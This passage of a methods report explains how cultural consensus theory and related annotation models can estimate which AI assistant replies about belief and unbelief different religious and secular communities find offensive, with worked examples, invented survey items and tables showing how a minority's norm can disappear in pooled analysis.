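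Even accurate predictions describe only what people believe about a norm. *Measurement in the Ultimatum and Dictator Games* warns that it would be an overstatement to say that experiments on such beliefs measure the norms themselves. For example, members of a parish might agree that a joke is offensive but do nothing when somebody tells it.

### Collecting the items

The researchers should start with free listing rather than their own guesses about what would offend people. In free listing, they ask members of each community to name as many examples of something as they can, and note which ones come up repeatedly. Here they could ask people to "list things an AI assistant might say about belief or unbelief that would offend people in your parish." They should also ask for things that outsiders wrongly expect to offend the community, because otherwise the list will consist almost entirely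 of insults.

Boiger and colleagues interviewed 37 Belgian students about times they had felt offended or humiliated. Interviews like these tend to bring up memorable events, so another 39 students kept diaries of anger and shame for a week, which added more ordinary ones. The researchers cut each story down to what the person was doing, how the people involved were related, and what happened. They then randomly drew 20 of the resulting 144 anger situations for other students to rate. Oravecz and colleagues similarly had one group suggest items and another judge them, and added items from earlier research.

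The items in one analysis should all concern the same topic. The basic model assumes that an informant is equally likely to know the answer to every question, but someone who knows which jokes about scripture a congregation dislikes may have little idea how it feels about euthanasia. Romney and colleagues warn that a few questions unlike the rest can produce wrong inferences about those questions. They had more confidence in a study of diseases, partly because it asked the same thing about each disease. A company interested in both humour and sexual ethics should therefore prepare two lists.

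The usual advice is to have at least 20 items. A scale with several points is better than yes or no because each answer carries more information. Romney and colleagues needed about five true-or-false questions to match the reliability of one fill-in-the-blank question. A seven-point scale, like the one Boiger and colleagues used, would suit questions about offence, although people use scales differently and the analysis has to allow for that.

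A higher answer should also mean "more offensive" on every question. Alternating "Is this offensive?" with "Is this acceptable?" to catch careless informants can make a consensus model less accurate. McCoy and Prelec reversed the recorded answers to half the questions in each of their seven datasets. On four of them, a version of CCT that had performed well on the original data then did no better than chance, because it estimates each person's general tendency to answer "true".

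### Why near-total agreement can look like no consensus

Researchers should choose items so that they expect the community to judge about 30% to 70% of them offensive. People can agree on every item, as long as they judge some offensive and others not.

The reason is that researchers often measure agreement by correlating informants' answers. A correlation shows whether two people's answers rise and fall together across items. If both people call everything offensive, the only variation in their answers comes from mistakes.

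In an invented example, two informants answer 20 yes-or-no items. Each gives the community's answer 95% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated.

| Items the community finds offensive | How often the two informants agree | Expected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 20 | 90.5% | 0.81 |
| 14 of 20 | 90.5% | 0.78 |
| 18 of 20 | 90.5% | 0.61 |
| 19 of 20 | 90.5% | 0.45 |
| 20 of 20 | 90.5% | 0 |

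The informants know the norm equally well in every row. If *q* is the share of items that the community finds offensive and *p* is the chance that an informant answers correctly, the covariance between two informants' answers is *q*(1 − *q*)(2*p* − 1)². This shrinks to zero as *q* approaches 1. With a list made only of shocking items, the eigenvalue ratio would make it look as if the community had no shared norm, even though its members agree almost completely.

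Counting matching answers and correcting for guesses avoids this problem, and would give 0.81 in every row. But if everything on the list is offensive, someone who ticks "offensive" without reading would match the community perfectly. Romney and colleagues suggest comparing the two methods when response bias is a concern. A balanced list makes both methods more trustworthy, because someone who answers this way would get about half the items wrong. A seven-point scale also helps, because people can agree about which of 20 offensive items are the worst.

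The disease study gives an example of a good list. Twenty-four people in a Guatemalan town sorted 27 diseases into contagious and not contagious. They agreed unanimously that measles, whooping cough and smallpox were contagious and that six others, including arthritis and diabetes, were not. Most people called 13 of the 27 contagious, almost an even split. The main pattern of agreement accounted for 69% of the variation in the data and the next for 8%. When informants sorted the same diseases by whether they needed hot or cold medicines, no disease got a unanimous answer, and the first two patterns accounted for 23% and 20%. The informants genuinely disagreed, and Romney and colleagues concluded that they had no coherent shared beliefs on the subject.

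A list also has to be balanced for every community that will judge it. The atheists in Ott and Schweizer's study objected to very few jokes. If they had also said that other atheists would object to very few, a correlation-based analysis might have found no consensus among them. A small pilot in each community would reveal this imbalance before the main study.

### Six sample items

These invented items all concern what an assistant says about belief and unbelief. The right-hand column gives guesses for a pilot to test.

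| Item | Who might object |
|---|---|
| A user asks for a joke about prayer. The assistant describes God's voicemail, which asks callers to hold until Judgement Day. | Few people |
| A user asks why people are religious. The assistant answers that they never outgrew the need for a parent. | Many believers |
| A user asks what Freud thought of religion. The assistant explains that he traced it to a child's longing for a protective father. | Few people |
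| A user asks whether atheists can raise good children. The assistant answers that they can, but that the children will have no real basis for right and wrong. | Many unbelievers |
| A user asks how to comfort an atheist friend whose mother has died. The assistant suggests telling her that grief may open her heart to God. | Many unbelievers |
| A user who has mentioned being a practising Christian asks for help with doubt. The assistant replies that doubt is usually the first step in growing out of religion. | Many believers |

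If the guesses are right, each community would object to two of the six, which is just inside the recommended range. A full list would need more items of each kind.

The remarks about needing a parent and about Freud express much the same idea, but in the first the assistant asserts it about believers, and in the second it reports Freud's opinion in answer to a question about him. The joke about voicemail might be harmless if a user asked for it, but hurtful if the user had asked how to pray for a dying child. The final reply might be welcome if the user with doubts had said she was leaving the church and wanted encouragement.

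Each item should state what the user asked and anything relevant that the model knows about the user. Informants who saw only the replies would have to imagine these circumstances, and would imagine different ones. Changing the request or the information about the user creates a new version of the item. Researchers could show different versions to randomly chosen informants to estimate how much a request or a user's faith affects their answers.

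### Translation and authorship

Boiger and colleagues wrote their questionnaire in English, had native speakers translate it into Dutch, and had a bilingual member of the team check the result. They also gave the characters in the stories names common among students of that age. "Offensive" may be the hardest word to translate. If the nearest word in another language is closer to "blasphemous", informants will judge slights to God more harshly than slights to atheists, and this effect of the translation will look like a difference in norms. Asking some bilingual informants to rate both versions would reveal the worst of these problems. Jokes that depend on wordplay are best left out, or replaced with local ones that the researchers analyse separately.

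Who writes the survey items can change the findings even when the translation is good. When Belgian students rated situations from Belgium, they thought the more shameful ones happened more often, but this pattern disappeared when they rated situations from the United States. Similarly, a list of offences that secular engineers in California compiled might show how Muslims react to what the engineers expect to offend them, and miss what Muslims would have mentioned first.

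Each community should therefore contribute a similar number of items, and the researchers should record which community wrote each one. They can then check whether a community's norm looks the same on its own items as on everyone else's. Humanist groups should contribute too, since believers may not realise which well-meant remarks unbelievers find insulting.

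## Estimating the shared answers and each informant's competence

Once members of a parish have said which replies most of the parish would find offensive, a researcher has to combine their answers into a single answer key. The single-key model of Romney and colleagues estimates the key and each informant's competence together, from how often informants agree with one another. It handles true-or-false, multiple-choice and fill-in-the-blank questions. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) calls the true-or-false version the General Condorcet Model.

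### What the model assumes

Romney and colleagues make three assumptions. The first, which they call common truth, is that all informants share one answer key. The model therefore does not apply to a parish that contains two camps with different norms.

Informants must also answer independently, so that they agree only because they know the same key or happen to make the same guess. A married couple who fill in the survey together break this assumption, because they will share mistakes as well as knowledge. If informants do answer independently, their answers should be uncorrelated once they are marked right or wrong. Knowing that one person was wrong about a joke about Lent wouldn't help predict whether another person was.

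The last assumption is that all items are equally difficult. This is rarely true, but when Romney and colleagues simulated fairly large differences in difficulty, the method still worked well. They also describe a weaker condition that might be enough in some situations, which is that informants who do better on one part of the list also do better on the rest.

Their calculations also rely on the simplifying assumption that people who don't know an answer are equally likely to guess any of the options. This is doubtful for offence, since someone unsure about a joke may be more inclined to say it is fine.

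### From agreement to competence

An informant's competence, *D*, is the probability that they know the answer to an item. If they don't know it, they guess among *L* options and are right one time in *L*. Their chance of answering correctly is therefore

*D* + (1 − *D*)/*L*.

On yes-or-no items, someone with a competence of .8 is right 90% of the time, because they know 80% of the answers and guess half of the rest correctly.

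Nobody can observe this directly without the key, but a researcher can count how often two informants give the same answer. They can match in several ways:

- Both know the answer, with probability *D*₁*D*₂.
- One knows it and the other guesses it, with probability *D*₁(1 − *D*₂)/*L* + *D*₂(1 − *D*₁)/*L*.
- Neither knows it and they make the same guess, right or wrong, with probability (1 − *D*₁)(1 − *D*₂)/*L*.

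Most of the terms cancel when added together, leaving

probability of a match = *D*₁*D*₂ + (1 − *D*₁*D*₂)/*L*.

The key does not appear in this formula, which is why the method works without one. If *M* is the share of items on which the two informants match, rearranging the formula gives an estimate of the product of their competences:

*D*₁*D*₂ ≈ (*LM* − 1)/(*L* − 1).

For yes-or-no items, the corrected value is twice the share of matches, minus 1. Two people who match half the time, as they would by tossing coins, get a value of zero. The estimate needs a list of items, because a single match or mismatch is almost no evidence of how often two people agree. McCoy and Prelec list this as one difference from their own method, which can be applied to a single question.

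One pair of informants gives one equation with two unknown competences, so it has no unique solution. Three informants form three pairs, which give three equations, just enough to solve for three competences. Larger groups have far more pairs than informants (41 people form 820 pairs), and because of chance variation, no set of competences will fit them all exactly. Romney and colleagues therefore use a form of factor analysis to find the competences that minimize the squared errors.

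### A worked example

In this invented example, Ruth, Daniel and Leah belong to the same synagogue. They each read 100 replies and judge whether most members of the synagogue would find each one offensive. Ruth's and Daniel's answers match on 74% of the replies, Ruth's and Leah's on 70%, and Daniel's and Leah's on 65%. The corrected values are .48, .40 and .30.

Multiplying Ruth's two values and dividing by the third leaves the square of her competence: .48 × .40 / .30 = .64, so her competence is .8. Dividing .48 and .40 by .8 gives competences of .6 for Daniel and .5 for Leah.

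The next step is to estimate the answer key. Ruth is right 90% of the time and wrong 10% of the time, so if she calls a reply offensive, the odds that it is offensive rise ninefold. On any yes-or-no item, a yes vote multiplies the odds of yes by (1 + *D*)/(1 − *D*), and a no vote divides them by the same amount. Daniel's vote changes the odds by a factor of 4 and Leah's by a factor of 3. The model starts from even odds and can multiply these factors together because it treats the informants' answers as independent.

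| Who says "offensive" | Odds that it is offensive | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth, Daniel and Leah | 9 × 4 × 3 = 108 | .99 |
| Ruth and Daniel | 9 × 4 / 3 = 12 | .92 |
| Ruth and Leah | 9 × 3 / 4 = 6.75 | .87 |
| Ruth alone | 9 / (4 × 3) = 0.75 | .43 |

If Ruth alone objects, Daniel and Leah narrowly outvote her. But if her competence were .9 instead of .8, her vote would multiply the odds by 19, and she would outvote them with a .61 probability of being right.

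With so few informants, small changes in the data change the results a lot. The next table changes only how often Daniel and Leah match, and keeps Ruth's matches with the others the same.

| Daniel and Leah match on | Ruth's competence | Daniel's | Leah's | Probability of "offensive" if only Ruth objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | .98 | .49 | .41 | .93 |
| 65% | .80 | .60 | .50 | .43 |
| 80% | .57 | .85 | .71 | .05 |

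Chance alone could easily lower Daniel and Leah's match rate from 65% to 60%, even with 100 items. Ruth's estimated competence would then be almost perfect, although none of her answers had changed. A rate of 80% might mean that Daniel and Leah had discussed the items. Their agreement would raise their own estimates and make Ruth appear to know the synagogue least, even though she may know it best. With 30 informants, each person's estimated competence would depend on matches with 29 others, so chance would matter much less. Conferring could still distort the estimates if enough people did it.

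### Tests against known answers

Romney and colleagues tested the model on a subject with known answers. They asked 41 students at the University of California, Irvine, whether each of 40 general-knowledge statements of medium difficulty was true or false. They then estimated each student's competence using only how often the students' answers matched one another's, and compared these estimates with the students' actual scores, corrected for guessing. The correlation was .93. The estimates were slightly too high on average, at .54 compared with an actual average of .49.

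The estimated key was right about every statement except the claim that the star of the film *Spartacus* was named Burton, which most of the students believed.

The model's answer could also count as correct when the students and the test's compilers made the same mistake. One true/false item was that the Italian city destroyed by Vesuvius in AD 79 was called Herculaneum. The answer in the official key is "false", presumably because the compilers had Pompeii in mind, but the eruption destroyed Herculaneum as well. The students agreed with the key, so the model's answer was counted as correct.

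The researchers then picked four of the students, two with high competence and two with low, and repeated the analysis with only their answers. The model recovered 37 of the 40 correct answers. It gave 28 of its answers a probability of at least 99%, and all 28 were right. On ten questions the students split two against two, so a majority vote would have tied. The model got seven of these right, whereas tossing a coin would get five on average. It gave one of its three wrong answers a probability of 98%.

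The model can weight a competent informant's answer heavily. On one question, the most competent of the four informants, with an estimated competence of .91, answered "true", and the other three answered "false". The model estimated the probability of "true" at .4999, so that informant's answer counted almost exactly as much as the other three together.

The model also did well on two multiple-choice university exams. Its estimates of competence correlated at .978 with the marks of 60 students in a history of psychology course, and at .89 with those of 35 students in a course on the psychology of humour.

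These tests are impressive, but they all concern facts that some students had learned and others hadn't. Other evidence that Romney and colleagues cite suggests how to test the model without an official answer key. The anthropologist James Boster led Aguaruna informants through gardens and asked them to name the varieties of manioc growing there. The people who agreed most with others also gave the most consistent answers when he asked them again. Researchers studying offence could likewise repeat some items a few weeks later. If informants with high estimated competence were no more consistent than the rest, the researchers would have reason to doubt the estimates.

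Romney and colleagues also cite a study of corporal punishment, which is closer to the topic of offence. The researchers used how closely people agreed with the shared view of appropriate discipline to predict whether their families used physical punishment. A similar test for offence might check whether competence predicts whom a congregation trusts to choose the jokes for a parish supper.

### The eigenvalue ratio

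The model will produce an answer key even when informants share no answers, so a researcher needs to check whether the model fits the data. If it does, one competence score per informant should be enough to approximate the whole table of corrected matches, with each entry close to the product of two informants' scores.

Factor analysis finds the list that best reproduces the table, then a second list that best accounts for the remainder, and so on. Each list's eigenvalue measures how much of the table it accounts for. In the example of Ruth, Daniel and Leah, the first eigenvalue is .64 + .36 + .25 = 1.25, and the others are zero because three competences can fit three pairs perfectly. With more informants, there is always some remainder due to chance, so the check is whether it is small and has no clear pattern.

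For the 41 students, the first five eigenvalues were 13.95, 2.71, 2.28, 2.06 and 1.96. The eigenvalue ratio, the first divided by the second, was 5.1. In the Guatemalan disease study, the ratio was between 8 and 9 for contagion but slightly above 1 for hot and cold medicines. Romney and colleagues required only that the first factor account for "several times as much variance" as the next, and the usual minimum is 3 to 1.

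They also require every value in the first list to be positive, a check that can reveal a second answer key when the ratio does not. Suppose a pool has 80 secular and 20 devout informants who are all equally competent, but the two groups' answer keys are unrelated. Members of different groups would match only by chance, so their corrected matches would be about zero. The first eigenvalue would reflect the secular group and the second the devout group, in proportion to their sizes. Their ratio would be about 4 to 1, enough to pass the customary test even though the pool has two keys. But the devout informants' values in the first list would be scattered around zero, and many would be negative.

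The average correlation between informants is also useful, and for true-or-false items it is approximately the square of their average competence. It was .30 for the students, .69 for the questions about contagion and .13 for those about hot and cold medicines. Romney and colleagues think the assumptions probably fail when this correlation is much below .3.

### Rating scales

The formula for matches does not suit a seven-point scale, because it would treat a 6 and a 7 as complete disagreement. Researchers using rating scales therefore usually use a looser version of CCT, often called the informal model. They calculate the correlation between each pair of informants' ratings and factor the table of correlations. An informant's competence is then how closely their ratings follow the shared pattern, rather than the proportion of answers they know. The estimated answer to each item is the average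 rating, weighted by competence.

Suppose Ruth, Daniel and Leah have the same competences as before, and rate a joke 6, 3 and 2 out of 7. The weighted average is (.8 × 6 + .6 × 3 + .5 × 2)/1.9 = 4.0, compared with an ordinary average of 3.7. Competence makes less difference here than in the original model. Someone with a competence of .95 would get less than twice Leah's weight, but in the original model their yes-or-no vote would multiply the odds by 39, while Leah's would multiply them by 3.

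If Daniel habitually rates every item two points higher than Leah, this response bias doesn't affect correlations, but it raises every answer when the researcher averages the ratings. Putting each person's ratings on a common scale first would prevent this, but would also remove information about the overall level. The researcher would know which jokes the synagogue finds worse than others, but not whether it finds any of them seriously offensive. A separate yes-or-no question would help recover that information, which is important for setting a sensitivity policy.

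Pothugunta and Lalor used a form of the informal model to analyse the World Values Survey. Each informant's value shrinks as the sample grows, so they divide it by a value near the top of the range to make groups of different sizes comparable. They also drop the minus signs, which is risky in a study of offence. An informant who consistently gives the opposite of the majority's answers has a large negative value. Without the sign, that informant would appear highly competent, and their answers would count heavily towards the consensus.

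More elaborate models estimate people's rating habits directly. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* describes versions of CCT in which each informant has a private impression of an item and a personal way of converting it into a rating. One number represents how far an informant shifts all their ratings up or down, and another represents how much they stretch or compress them. These models can also allow some questions to be harder than others. They are probably the best choice for a large study, but they need more data because they have more to estimate.

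### Similar models for machine-learning labels

Statisticians and computer scientists have developed much the same idea for other purposes. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a method for estimating how often errors enter patients' records when nobody knows the true answers. The method alternates between estimating the answers from each observer's error rates and estimating the error rates from the answers, until the estimates stabilize. Researchers now use it to combine labels from paid raters.

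In *Learning Whom to Trust with MACE*, Hovy, Berg-Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2013) designed a simpler model to deal with raters who click through tasks for money. They assume that a rater either gives the true label or is "spamming", which means choosing a label out of personal habit, such as always picking the first option. This is the single-key model's know-or-guess structure with uneven guessing added, although they cite no work on CCT.

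The models differ mainly in how they describe a person's mistakes:

| Model | How a person answers | Numbers to estimate per person, 2 options | Numbers to estimate per person, 4 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-key | Knows the answer or guesses evenly | 1 | 1 |
| MACE | Gives the true label or follows a personal habit | 2 | 4 |
| Dawid and Skene | Has separate error rates for each true answer | 2 | 12 |

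For yes-or-no items, MACE and the Dawid–Skene model describe people in almost the same way, except that MACE does not allow for anyone who does worse than guessing. The single-key model is the special case in which people are as likely to miss an offensive item as to object to a harmless one.

That special case could be seriously wrong for offence. In an invented and deliberately extreme example, half the items on a list offend the community, and every informant knows 60% of the answers and says "not offensive" whenever they are unsure. Any two informants will give the same answer on every harmless item and on 52% of the offensive ones, or 76% overall. The single-key model would then estimate everyone's competence at .72 instead of .6.

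The effect on the answer key is worse. Nobody in this community objects to a harmless item, so a single objection proves that an item is offensive. But if two out of five informants objected, the single-key model would put the probability of "offensive" at only .14. The eigenvalue ratio would not reveal the problem, because every pair of informants would agree equally often. A model with separate error rates could account for objections being more informative than approvals. Relying on the single-key model alone would therefore be a mistake where people tend to give jokes the benefit of the doubt.

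In *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, Passonneau and Carpenter give an example of how much it can matter to use separate error rates for each rater. Two of three raters put an item in category 1, and the third puts it in category 2, but the Dawid–Skene model gives category 1 a probability of only .11. This is because the first two raters wrongly choose category 1 for 40% and 30% of the items that belong in category 2, and because only 20% of all items belong in category 1. If the categories were equally common, the probability would be .34, so category 2 would still be more likely.

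The Dawid–Skene model has the same difficulty as CCT when there are only two informants. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used the model to combine labels from two language models and started the estimates from 400 human labels. A company could similarly include a few items that a community undoubtedly does or doesn't find offensive.

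On factual tasks, these models usually improve on majority voting, but only slightly. When Hovy and colleagues tested MACE on judging whether one sentence follows from another, it raised accuracy from 90% to 93%. On a task about word meanings, both methods reached 99%. MACE was better at identifying reliable raters, and its trust scores correlated at about .9 with raters' true accuracy on all three tasks they tested. MACE can also withhold its least certain answers. Leaving out a tenth of the sentence items raised accuracy on the rest to at least 95%, and a company could send the omitted items to more informants.

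Judgements of offence are a harder case, because a rater who disagrees may be sincere. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, using DICES-350, a dataset in which 123 people rated the safety of the same 350 items. Other quality checks had already identified 19 of the raters as spammers. The researchers removed the raters who scored lowest on MACE and two other measures, and found that removing the lowest 2% to 4% worked best. Beyond about 5%, the methods increasingly removed sincere people with unusual opinions, and the average ratings moved away from those of the genuine raters.

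Most spammers answered much like everyone else, and those who stood out tended to repeat one answer. The single-key model can overestimate the competence of people who do this. If 70% of the items on a list are harmless, someone who marks every item "not offensive" without reading any of them will get a competence of about .4. Attention checks and response times are safer grounds for excluding informants than low competence.

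In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) extend MACE by giving each known group of raters its own true label for every item. They simulated 150 raters in two groups that disagreed about some of the items, with one group four times the size of the other. The new model's competence scores correlated with the raters' true competence at .81 on average, compared with .58 for MACE. As the groups disagreed more, MACE and the other models that assume one true answer per item became worse at recovering the smaller group's labels.

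The advantage did not carry over to real ratings of offensiveness. Ivey and colleagues grouped raters by gender, age, race and education, but not by religion, and found no significant difference between classifiers trained on their method's labels and those trained on labels from the other methods. On reading the items, they found that many depended on individual judgement, such as whether swearing spoils an encouraging remark.

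## Detecting more than one set of shared answers

Ivey and colleagues had to tell their model which group each rater belonged to, whereas a multi-key model identifies the groups from the answers. Lacy, Snodgrass and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Formal Method for Detecting and Describing Cultural Complexity* that CCT originally relied on researchers to define the groups in advance.

### How a multi-key model describes an answer

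*Cultural consensus theory for continuous responses* (Anders, Oravecz and Batchelder, 2014) presents a multi-key model for ratings on a continuous scale, such as a slider from 0 to 100. The researcher assumes that there are *V* answer keys and that each informant follows exactly one. The model treats each rating as the result of three steps.

1. The informant's key contains a value for the item, *T*.
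2. The informant forms an impression of that value, *Y*, which equals *T* plus a random error. The typical size of the error is the informant's personal error level multiplied by the difficulty of the item, and an item can be harder under one key than under another.
3. The informant turns the impression into a rating, *X* = *aY* + *b*, where *b* shifts all of that person's ratings (the shifting bias) and *a* stretches or squeezes them (the scaling bias).

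The calculation stretches the slider so that its midpoint is zero and its two ends are infinitely far away. In an invented example, a joke about a saint has a value of 1 in a parish's key, or 73 on the slider. Maria's impression of the joke is 1.2. She finds most things fairly offensive and sees little difference between them, so her *a* is 0.5 and her *b* is 1. Her rating is 0.5 × 1.2 + 1 = 1.6, or 83 on the slider. Given enough of Maria's other ratings, the model can attribute nearly all of the 10-point gap to her way of using the scale and very little to ignorance of the parish. In this model, a competent informant has a low error level.

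A seven-point scale needs a slightly different model for ordered categories, which adds cut-points that divide the continuous scale into steps. Each informant's biases move or stretch those cut-points. *Consensus Analysis for Populations With Latent Subgroups* introduces the software package CCTpack, which fits multi-key models to true-or-false, ordered and continuous answers.

### Agreement within groups and between them

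Anders and colleagues prove a simple rule for how closely two informants' ratings should correlate. It is the product of three numbers:

(first informant's correlation with their own key) × (second informant's correlation with their own key) × (correlation between the two keys).

The rule holds because informants make their errors independently. Random errors weaken every correlation between informants' ratings, but any correlation that remains comes from their answer keys. The biases *a* and *b* don't affect correlations.

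Suppose every informant's ratings correlate at .8 with their own group's key, and the secular and devout keys correlate at .25. The ratings of two informants from the same group then correlate at .8 × .8 = .64, while those of a secular informant and a devout one correlate at .8 × .8 × .25 = .16.

*An Extended Cultural Consensus Theory Model to Account for Cognitive Processes* (Oravecz, Faust and Batchelder, 2014) describes a test that works on any four people. If all four share a key, multiplying the correlation within one pair by the correlation within the other should give the same product however the four are paired. With two secular and two devout informants, pairing within groups gives .64 × .64 = .41 and pairing across groups gives .16 × .16 = .03, so no single key could produce this pattern.

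Factor analysis makes a similar comparison across all informants at once. With 50 secular and 50 devout informants, the first two eigenvalues are 40 and 24, so their ratio is about 1.7. This is below the customary threshold of 3 to 1, so the test correctly rejects the single-key model.

It would have passed if the keys had been more alike. For two groups of equal size and equal competence, the ratio is (1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*), where *r* is the correlation between the keys, so it reaches 3 when *r* is .5. Two communities could disagree about many jokes and still have keys that correlate at .5, because both would presumably rank a crude insult above a mild pun. A company whose list mixes shocking and harmless replies can therefore expect a high ratio, even if its communities disagree about everything in between.

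### How a minority disappears

The ratio also depends on how many people from each group are in the pool. The next table keeps the same two keys and the same .8 for every informant and changes only the numbers of secular and devout informants. The last two columns show the competence that a single-key analysis would give each group.

| Secular and devout informants | First eigenvalue | Second eigenvalue | Ratio | Secular competence | Devout competence |
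|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 40.0 | 24.0 | 1.7 | .63 | .63 |
| 75 and 25 | 49.4 | 14.6 | 3.4 | .79 | .29 |
| 90 and 10 | 58.0 | 6.0 | 9.7 | .80 | .22 |

The pool passes the 3-to-1 test once the larger group exceeds about 72% of informants. With 90 secular and 10 devout informants, the ratio is higher than in most published studies. The devout informants know their own community's norms exactly as well as the secular informants know theirs, but in the results they appear to know the shared culture poorly.

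The other usual checks don't show that there are two keys. The keys overlap a little, so all 100 values on the first factor are positive and their average is fairly high, at .74.

An ordinary average would give the devout informants more weight than the informal model does. Suppose the secular informants rate a joke 2 out of 7 and the devout informants rate it 6. The plain average is 2.4. The informal model weights people by competence, which cuts the devout informants' share of the total weight from 10% to 3% and gives 2.1. A company that adopted CCT to keep minority views from being lost in an average, and checked only the eigenvalue ratio, would have made the problem worse.

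Researchers still rely on this guideline to study community norms. *Measuring community norms around women's empowerment in the West Bank* applied a threshold of 3.0 to the answers of 392 people, though it also planned tests of subgroups. In a sample of that size, a community of 39 people would be in the same position as the ten devout informants.

Gatewood and Cameron's *Consensus Analysis and Subcultural Variation* describes a similar result from a survey of 277 residents of the Turks and Caicos Islands. Residents rated how far they agreed with 119 statements about tourism. The ratio for the whole sample was 4.5, but the 40 people from North and Middle Caicos had an average competence of only .22, compared with averages between .53 and .60 for the other island groups.

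That .22 matches the figure for the invented devout minority, but it has a different explanation. When Gatewood and Cameron analysed each island group separately, South Caicos had a ratio of 7.2, Grand Turk (with Salt Cay) 6.0 and Providenciales 4.9. North and Middle Caicos together had a ratio of 2.3, and eight of the 40 people there scored below zero. Those residents had no detectable answer key of their own, whereas the ten devout informants would agree closely if analysed by themselves. A low competence score is consistent with either situation, and also with ignorance of a norm that is shared.

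Researchers can analyze groups separately only if they suspect the right group. Without suspecting a particular group, they can compare the actual agreement between informants with the agreement the single-key model predicts. In the 90-and-10 pool, the model predicts that two devout informants will correlate at .22 × .22, or about .05, but they actually correlate at .64. Everyone else's agreement is close to the prediction, so the ten devout informants are easy to identify.

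*What makes partnerships work?* used this kind of check on people's beliefs about why partnerships succeed. The overall ratio was 2.96, just below the 3.0 cutoff. The researchers subtracted the predicted agreement from the observed agreement, and the remainder still correlated at .75 with the observed agreement. They concluded that the group had an overall consensus with some variation between subgroups, which seems more useful than reporting only whether the ratio reached 3.0.

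The second factor contains much the same information. In the invented pool, the devout informants have values of about .77 on it and the secular informants are close to zero. But a very small group may go undetected. Three devout informants among 97 secular ones would produce a second eigenvalue of about 1.8, which could arise by chance alone with a list of 30 items. Anders and colleagues warn that extra keys may not show up as extra factors when the groups are small or the keys are highly correlated.

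### Choosing the number of keys

Anders and colleagues' model requires the researcher to set *V*, the number of answer keys, before fitting it. They recommend starting with a scree plot, which shows the eigenvalues from largest to smallest. Typically a few large values come first, followed by a drop and then a slow, roughly straight decline that reflects noise. The number of values before the drop suggests how many keys to try.

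The researcher then fits the model with several values of *V* near that number, generates 500 artificial datasets from each fitted model, and calculates their eigenvalues. A value of *V* passes if the real data's eigenvalues fall among the artificial ones. The researcher chooses the smallest *V* that passes, although deciding whether a value passes requires some judgement from looking at a graph.

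A second check is whether all items are equally difficult. If they are, informants' underlying impressions should vary by about the same amount on every item that their key covers. If impressions vary much more on some items than on others, the researcher should let difficulty differ between items.

Anders and colleagues tested the procedure on simulated answers to 30 items from 60 informants, 20 for each of three answer keys. Models with one or two keys could not reproduce the eigenvalues. The three-key model could, and it put every informant in the right group. A four-key model also reproduced them, but it assigned no one to its fourth group. In other simulations, the model recovered groups of as few as six members when there were 30 items, and groups of 25 members when there were only nine items. These results are encouraging for studies of small congregations, but the model itself generated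 the data, so all its assumptions were true.

Real answers can be harder to sort into distinct sets. In a study of health beliefs, 66 people used a slider to rate how important 30 habits were for good health. At first glance, the scree plot suggested two sets of shared answers, and possibly a third. Anders and colleagues chose three, held by groups of 39, 14 and 13 people. The largest group thought avoiding genetically modified food was fairly unimportant, while the two smaller groups thought it was much more important. One of the smaller groups was also wary of animal products, while the other favoured them.

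The three keys correlated with each other at between .56 and .68, which is high enough for two equal groups to pass the 3-to-1 test. The evidence for a third key was thin. On a measure of fit where lower is better, the simplest two-key model scored 9,001 and the three-key model 8,996. But the two-key model failed the check on difficulty, and when the researchers allowed difficulty to vary, it consistently underestimated the second eigenvalue. Another team might reasonably have reported two groups. In a study of offence, that choice would have determined whether 13 people were treated as having their own norm or as unusual members of another community.

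*Cultural Mixture Modeling* (Mueller and Veinott, 2008) presents another method for detecting more than one set of shared answers. The researcher fixes the number of groups, assigns people to them at random, and works out the most likely answers for each group. Each person then moves to the group most likely to have produced their answers, and both steps repeat until the groups stop changing. The researcher runs this procedure for one group, two groups and so on, then chooses the number of groups using the Bayesian information criterion, which penalizes complexity because adding groups always improves the fit.

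The first test used 19 US Senate votes that mattered to the AFL-CIO, a trade union federation. The first eigenvalue was 25 times the second, far above the usual threshold, although Democrats and Republicans plainly did not agree. The ratio was so high because the parties voted in nearly opposite ways, and two opposite answer keys form a single pattern, with one party at the positive end and the other at the negative end. Only the signs of the senators' values showed the division, as more than half were negative.

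Mixture modelling without data on party membership found four groups of senators: 30 Democrats, 39 Republicans, a more conservative group of 15 Republicans, and a mostly moderate group of 14 Democrats, one independent and one Republican.

Mueller and Veinott also reanalysed the Guatemalan disease study. Like Romney and colleagues, they found that the 24 women shared one view of contagion. But where Romney and colleagues had found no shared beliefs about hot and cold medicines, they found two groups. The groups agreed about 13 of the 27 diseases. For the other 14, one group tended to match contagious diseases with hot treatments (a correlation of .79) and the other with cold treatments (−.85). Mueller and Veinott had selected these 14 because the groups disagreed about them, so the two correlations were almost certain to have opposite signs. But this selection did not guarantee such strong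 correlations, which suggest that each group was following a rule.

This result matters for a sensitivity policy because a company that stopped after the single-key test failed would conclude that the women had no shared norms to follow, when they may have had two sets. The finding comes from only 24 people, so it needs repeating.

The method's last example shows that the larger group is not always better informed. Twenty-one managers at a company reported, for every possible pair of managers, who went to whom for advice. About two thirds described a hierarchy in which people consulted a few senior managers. The other third described advice as much more evenly spread, and their description was closer to what the managers said about their own relationships. An analysis that assumed one set of shared answers would have tended to score that third as less competent.

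Newer models estimate the number of keys together with their other parameters. Gürkan and Suchow (2024), in *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI Through The Lens of Cultural Consensus*, extended the model of Anders and colleagues to allow, in principle, any number of keys. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* does the same in a model that also predicts answers for items nobody has rated. Researchers using these models do not have to choose *V*, but the estimate still depends on the model's assumptions about how people use the scale.

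### Pattern and level

Two communities can rank replies in the same order and still need different policies. In this invented example, five replies get the following average ratings on a seven-point scale.

| Item | Secular informants | Devout informants |
|---|---|---|
| Mild pun about a hymn | 1 | 3 |
| Joke about a dull sermon | 2 | 4 |
| Joke about a greedy priest | 3 | 5 |
| Joke about a saint's chastity | 4 | 6 |
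| Obscene joke about a prophet | 5 | 7 |

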